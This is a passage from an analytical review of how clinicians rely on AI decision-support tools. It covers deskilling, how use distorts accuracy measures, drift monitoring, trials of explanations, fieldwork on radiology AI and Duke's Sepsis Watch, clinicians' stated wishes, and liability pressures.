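The drop might also have a cause other than lost skill. A doctor who is used to seeing a green box around every polyp may search less carefully on days without the software, but recover the habit within a week if it is withdrawn. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to randomise centres to get the software early or late, and test the same doctors without it several times over the following months. Agweyu and colleagues cite the Polish study as a reason to look for similar effects from language models.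 Their own trial lasted under three months, which was too short to detect them.

### Use changes the data

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, its measured accuracy is no longer a straightforward guide to its quality. Suppose the kidney model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop kidney injury if nobody intervened. Doctors prevent half of these injuries by stopping harmful drugs and giving fluids. Only 15 of the flagged patients then develop kidney injury, so the model's positive predictive value appears to fall from 30% to 15%, even though its alerts helped prevent the other 15 injuries.

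A model retrained on those records would learn that patients like these seldom develop kidney injury, and would give them lower scores. Doctors would then stop intervening, and the injuries would come back. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk had learned the same kind of pattern, though in that case the effective treatment was ordinary hospital care.

With sepsis, the distortion can instead make alerts look more accurate, as the new Epic model shows, because an alert may prompt the orders that define a case. If alerts become more or less accurate after launch, a hospital therefore can't tell from this alone whether the model has improved or worsened.

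The cleanest way to evaluate alerts is to hide a small random share of them and see what happens to those patients. Few hospitals would accept this once staff believe that the alerts save lives, so a model needs to be run silently before anyone relies on it. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both Epic versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

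### Drift and monitoring

Models also become less accurate when the conditions in which they are used change, which is called drift. For example, a laboratory might buy a new analyser, a new virus might bring in many patients, or the hospital might start to measure lactate in everyone who arrives with a fever. If a model uses a lactate order as a sign that the doctor suspects serious illness, the last change would make its predictions unreliable, even though patients are no sicker or healthier than before.

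Hospitals can detect a change in a model's inputs faster than a change in its accuracy. If the share of patients with a lactate result jumps from 20% to 70%, a daily count will show it. But if the share of true alerts falls from 25% to 20%, a hospital would have to compare about 1,090 alerts from before the change with the same number from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At ten alerts a day, collecting each set would take almost four months, and far longer for a small group of patients.

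Hospitals therefore need to monitor the inputs, the number of alerts and the outcomes, and to record how often staff open the advice and act on it. In the emergency department, accuracy figures alone would have made the system look excellent. A sudden change in any of these measures is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't show what went wrong. Wong and colleagues note that there is no standard solution for drift caused by clinicians' responses to a model.

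### Trials that don't vary the explanation

None of these trials can show whether explanations help, because the researchers in Thailand, Sweden and Kenya compared a whole system with no system. The TREWS interviews suggest that clinicians can come to rely on a system without understanding how it works. They don't show whether clinicians relied on it at the right times, or whether an explanation would have made a difference.

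A live trial of explanations would be feasible. A hospital could show every clinician the same alerts and randomly choose which clinicians also see explanations. Suppose clinicians correctly dismiss 60% of false alerts and explanations raise this to 65%. If every alert were an independent test, about 1,470 false alerts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Alerts to the same clinician aren't independent, so the number needed might be several times higher, but a large hospital whose sepsis model produces many alerts could still collect enough within a year or so. The researchers would also have to check that explanations didn't lead clinicians to dismiss more true alerts.

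The effect on deaths would be far harder to measure. If the explanation lowered mortality from 15% to 14.5%, the trial would need about 79,000 patients in each group to detect the difference.

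## Workplace studies and interviews on how organisations shape reliance

Click logs recorded that the emergency doctors opened their AI tool less and less often, but not their reasons. Researchers can look for reasons by watching clinicians at work and asking them about cases they have just seen. This takes months, so most such studies cover a single hospital.

### Three departments in one hospital

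Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. They spent more than 500 hours there over ten months, starting in January 2019, and took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses. Each department used a neural network that had good published results but provided no explanation of its output. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the output, which differed from their opinion in most cases.

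| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CT scan in many thin slices | Mammogram, four flat and four 3D views | One X-ray of the hand |
| Radiologists' doubt before seeing the output | High | High | Lower |
| Output | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes around suspected cancers | An age, already entered in the report |
| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the area again, often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the area and dismissed the mark | Wondered about the reason but didn't investigate |

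When a lung radiologist saw an unexpected mark from the AI, they would zoom in, scroll through the neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier scans. One found three marks he hadn't expected, accepted two as nodules and rejected the third. Lebovitz and colleagues call this interrogating the AI, but the radiologists never learned how the network had arrived at its marks. They examined the patient's lung again, and sometimes they could guess what had caused a false mark, such as a piece of bone that looked like a nodule. The marks were useful because they showed radiologists where to look, like the annotations in Gaube's experiment with X-rays, whereas a bone age of 12 years doesn't point to any specific part of the image.

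Neither attitude nor seniority explains the difference between the departments. The bone-age radiologists had been enthusiastic about getting their tool, and within each of the three departments junior and senior staff used the tools in similar ways.

The study doesn't show that the lung radiologists relied on their tool appropriately, either. Nobody had full information on how the patients fared, so some of the revised diagnoses may have been worse than the first ones. The missing information also makes it hard to fault the breast radiologists. One had recalled a patient because of a spot the tool hadn't marked, and a week later a colleague judged the spot benign. The patient might have avoided the second visit if the first radiologist had trusted the tool, but only long-term follow-up could confirm that the tool was right.

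### A sepsis alert that gives no reasons

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes Sepsis Watch, a system that Duke University's hospital in North Carolina built for its own emergency department. Its deep-learning model calculates each adult patient's risk of sepsis every hour. The paper covers two and a half years of the project and draws on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation.

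The team did not set out to explain the scores. Experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, the recommended treatment is standard whatever the cause, and the team doubted that users could reliably understand how such a network relates its inputs to its output.

The team tried to earn trust in other ways. Clinicians helped choose the data and reviewed patients' charts to set the alert threshold. Before the launch, the system ran silently for three months while four clinical experts tried it out. Staff had a one-page sheet, modelled on drug labels, that covered the model's purpose and its performance on past patients. The sheet also listed two warnings: the model gave no rationale for high scores, and nobody had tested it in intensive care. A board that included senior researchers oversaw safety, and the clinical team discussed switching the system off if it didn't meet its targets.

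Staff took up Sepsis Watch, so a hospital can bring a model into routine care without explaining its predictions. This doesn't show that explanations are unnecessary, because no group of staff used a version with explanations, and the trial of the system's effect on care was still under way. The system's developers also wrote the paper, and a company had already licensed the model.

### Time and the number of alerts

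The breast radiologists each read images from more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on each patient. One more minute per patient on the tool's marks would have added at least an hour and 40 minutes to their day. Some told the researchers the marks weren't worth the time.

Lebovitz's team observed this workload directly, but the claim that it determined how the radiologists used the tool is an inference. The lung radiologists were also overstretched but still took the time to investigate. They had come to believe their tool found nodules they would otherwise miss, whereas the breast radiologists mostly saw theirs mark harmless spots they had already considered. Lack of time probably matters most when clinicians expect little from the advice.

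Duke's previous sepsis alert was a pop-up that appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes the staff as overwhelmed by notifications they had learned to ignore. By contrast, clinicians evaluated nearly 90% of TREWS sepsis alerts and confirmed 38% as sepsis, according to the American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*.

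A plausible inference from these counts is that people dismiss alerts because there are too many of them. But the two systems also differed in accuracy and design, and a doctor can cancel a pop-up after reading it carefully.

In some places, practical conditions determine whether clinicians get advice and whether they can act on it. Beede and colleagues (2020) found that lighting, internet connections and the distance to a referral hospital governed how Thai clinics used an AI system for eye screening. A photograph taken in poor light may be impossible to grade, and a slow connection can keep a queue of patients waiting. Even when the software works as intended, if a patient would lose a day's pay to reach the hospital, a nurse has reason to hesitate over a referral that may prove unnecessary. Adding a heatmap to the photograph would not solve these problems.

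### Nurses between the model and the doctor

Duke sent the new alerts to its rapid response nurses, a specialised team, to avoid another flood of pop-ups. A nurse watches the scores on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor about every patient whose risk is above 60% or who already meets the criteria for sepsis. The doctors don't see the app. At the 60% threshold, about four out of five high-risk flags were false.

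Nurses soon began to read a patient's record before calling the doctor, so that they could answer the doctor's questions. The designers had not planned this. The doctor therefore got an explanation from the nurse, about the patient rather than the model. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's output doesn't have to be explainable, but that clinicians still have to justify their decisions, and that getting from the output to a justified decision takes a lot of work.

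Much of that work was social. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe how the system disrupted working relationships that people then had to repair. PS News (2023) reports that they studied it for two years and found that it challenged the usual balance of power between doctors and nurses. Some doctors were annoyed by the nurses' calls. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* reports that nurses waited to call until a doctor would be more receptive, or discussed several patients in one call, and that the effort took an emotional toll on them. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* notes that the nurses relied on their knowledge of the team's schedules. Combining calls interrupts the doctor less often, but it can make the first patient wait, which is risky with sepsis.

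The researchers saw and heard about this work first-hand, but the two accounts are not independent. Elish is also an author of the Duke team's paper. The claim that doctors responded better to nurses than they would have to the same alerts on their own screens is an inference. Duke changed the model and who received its alerts at the same time, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes.

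The hospital also made clear that the doctor could reject any alert. Nurses were not allowed to diagnose or treat sepsis on their own. Sendak and colleagues observed that nurses and doctors both kept their professional discretion, and infer that respecting it made the tool work better.

In other workplaces, a software warning can reach staff as an order from a superior. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a Nevada emergency department where software flagged an elderly woman for sepsis. In response, the nurse in charge of the shift told a colleague, Adam Hart, to take her to a room immediately. To question the warning, Hart would have had to question that nurse as well, and no explanation on a screen would have made that easier.

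### Feedback, training and ownership of errors

Clinicians can learn when a system is unreliable only if they find out when it was wrong. At Duke, a committee discussed cases of missed sepsis and failed treatment every month, and the team presented the model's successes and failures at staff meetings. Sendak and colleagues report, based on observation and usage patterns, that staff may have believed the model too readily at first and adjusted later, but they give no measure of how well staff sorted good alerts from bad. The case reviews may have caused this change, but daily experience could have too. Feedback doesn't always work. In Vinas's experiment, for example, physicians still believed a useless drug worked after 60 immediate results.

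For the first two weeks of the pilot, Duke's staff trained nurses one to one during their shifts. Doctors were told about the system at faculty meetings, and many still didn't know about it during the first few weeks. The researchers observed the training and saw that many doctors were unaware of the system, but they can only infer what the training achieved. Some of the nurses had also helped design the system, which may have taught them more than the training did.

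The developers normally handed a project over to other staff after 12 months, but they kept responsibility for Sepsis Watch under the motto "we built it, we own it." They displayed the model's current scores on a large screen in their office. Leaders from nursing, emergency medicine and information technology met monthly to deal with complaints and changed the workflow several times. These arrangements are well documented, but their effect on reliance is again inferred.

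The radiologists in Lebovitz's study had much less control over their tools. Under US rules, an approved system could not keep learning from use, and its maker had to seek approval for new versions. A breast radiologist who saw the tool mark the same kind of harmless calcification every day could only keep dismissing the marks. At Duke, by contrast, someone nearby was responsible for listening to complaints. This difference could help explain why staff at Duke kept working with a tool whose alarms were usually wrong, while the radiologists lost patience with theirs, but no study has compared the two arrangements directly.

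### What clinicians say they want

In recent interviews, some clinicians have said they want an explanation mainly when they disagree with the system. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina a prototype that rated the risk that a patient's treatment would stop controlling the virus. One participant said they would open the explanation if the system rated a patient as high-risk when they would have chosen moderate or low, but probably not if they agreed with the rating.

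Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) heard something similar when they interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. Participants expected senior clinicians to look at explanations mainly when the output surprised them, while juniors might want more detail because they were still learning. The interviewers also showed participants two explanations of the same correct warning, produced by different methods. In one case, one method named the vital sign that triggered the alarm as the main factor, and the other didn't list it. This didn't bother participants much, provided the warning was accurate. Their attitude is reasonable because they would examine the patient anyway, but the interviews used only accurate warnings, and at the bedside clinicians wouldn't yet know whether a warning was accurate.

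If clinicians open explanations only when they disagree with the system, they won't open the explanation for a wrong suggestion they agree with, so it can't expose the error. Such shared errors can be common, as the simulated primary care consultations showed.

Some of the HIV clinicians wanted explanations for a different purpose, to help them decide what to do next. One said they would tackle a patient's lack of transport first if it accounted for half of the patient's risk. But a feature attribution, like the one in the prototype, describes the model, not the patient, so it can't show that arranging transport would halve the risk.

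Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five Danish psychologists who screen patients for online therapy. Their prototype suggested one of four treatments, displayed its uncertainty, and listed the answers and scores that counted for and against the suggestion. The psychologists liked these features because they resembled clinical reasoning. But they would rely on the model only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, and only with safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk. They also wanted continuing evidence of how well it performed.

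One junior doctor in Rahman's study worried that such tools would become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. If so, an alert could change the outcome of an argument between two doctors even if neither found it convincing.

### Why stated wishes are weak evidence

None of these participants treated a real patient with the tool they were discussing. The HIV clinicians saw a static mock-up with illustrative risk levels, the psychologists used invented patient records, and the Australians looked at a desktop prototype during a video call. Someone with an hour to discuss an explanation may value it but never open it on a busy shift. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter less as clinicians become familiar with a tool, but they interviewed each person only once, so this conclusion reflects what participants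 expected rather than an observed change.

People also have limited insight into what influences them. In the sepsis experiments, doctors' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to their behaviour, and the radiology departments showed a similar gap between opinions and behaviour in real work. The bone-age radiologists welcomed their tool and wanted to know which parts of the image it used, but they didn't investigate its results. The lung radiologists worked closely with their tool, although it gave them no explanation.

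Interviewers often ask about trust, which is a vague term. Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, reviewed 40 studies and found that only 15 defined the term, each differently. A doctor who says she trusts a system might mean that she believes its scores, that she would act on them, or that she doesn't object to having it on the ward.

Interviews are better for finding out what a tool lacks. The HIV clinicians pointed out that housing and insurance affect whether patients get their medicine, and that the prototype's timeline labelled visits by number instead of date. Designers can use both points, but can't predict from them how closely clinicians would follow the finished system.

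### Who gets the blame

Some of the prescribers in the HIV study worried about liability. The concern is that clinicians will be blamed for systems they can't properly check. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, a November Axios article (Bettelheim, 2026), quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who argue that responsibility shifts unduly to clinicians because people think they control the technology. The researchers noted that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the software's makers, the hospitals that adopted it or the regulators. Laws that require human review may reinforce this view, because they formally leave the clinician in control even if she has only three minutes per patient.

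The same article describes experiments in which mock jurors judged invented malpractice cases. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage, jurors sided against the radiologist 72.9% of the time. When a radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged, and the patient died, they did so 78.7% of the time. Both rates were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. The article doesn't give those lower rates, so it is unclear how much the AI's disagreement increased them.

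Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they were told how often the AI was wrong. That makes sense, because a missed warning looks less careless if most of the system's warnings are false. The lead author, Michael Bernstein of Brown University, worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

This could increase reliance regardless of what an explanation shows. Suppose a doctor receives 100 alerts, and the explanations and her own examinations give her good reason to think each has only a 5% chance of being true. If she dismisses them all, she will be right about 95 times, but about five patients will be ill and have a dismissed warning in their records. A jury would hear about one of those five and none of the other 95. Ordering a scan for everyone would protect her, and she wouldn't have to pay for it. If a better explanation lowered the chance to 2%, two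 such patients would remain, and she would still gain little for herself by dismissing the alerts.

Doctors would probably feel more pressure to follow the tool when it raises an alarm than when it offers reassurance. One breast radiologist told Lebovitz's team that the tool's failure to mark a worrying spot was no reason to skip a biopsy. A cautious doctor might therefore follow the software whenever it suggests more tests and ignore it when it suggests fewer. This would prevent some missed diagnoses but remove much of the benefit of a system that is good at ruling out disease.

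An explanation could also affect the court case. A heatmap that highlighted a corner of the image would help a doctor defend dismissing an alert, whereas a sensible-looking one might make the same decision seem negligent. The experiments Bettelheim describes did not include either possibility.

It is also an inference that jurors' verdicts affect how doctors behave. There are few legal precedents, and the two cases involved doctors who missed something the AI had found. Doctors could also be sued for harming a patient by following wrong advice, which would discourage them from relying on the AI. To find out which pressure is stronger, researchers would have to ask the same jurors to judge both kinds of error, then test whether doctors who know the results decide differently.

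Hospitals and lawmakers could reduce the pressure without changing the software. Bernstein and his colleagues found that doctors could lower their legal risk by double-checking the AI's results, if they have time. In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Published error rates would help jurors, and doctors could use them long before a case reached court.

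### What a study of one hospital can establish

The three radiology departments belonged to the same hospital, so a hospital-wide policy is unlikely to explain why only one of them investigated its tool's results. But the departments also differed in their images, diseases, workloads and software, and three departments are too few to determine which difference mattered most. The lung radiologists might have behaved like their colleagues if their tool had marked as many harmless spots, or if they had only had a single X-ray to check.

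Sepsis Watch shows that the arrangement is possible, but Duke had advantages that other hospitals may lack. It had its own machine-learning experts, support from senior managers, and a new full-time post to help staff adopt the system. Another hospital could license the model without getting any of these, and if its staff then ignored the alerts, the model's accuracy at Duke would do little to explain why.

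Fieldwork is still the best way to discover behaviour that nobody thought to measure. The nurses' habit of reading a patient's record before calling wasn't part of the design, and a trial that counted only alerts and deaths would have missed it. Once researchers know about such a habit, they can test whether it matters. For example, a group of hospitals could randomly assign emergency departments to send the same alerts either to nurses or straight to doctors, then compare how many true and false alerts the doctors acted on.
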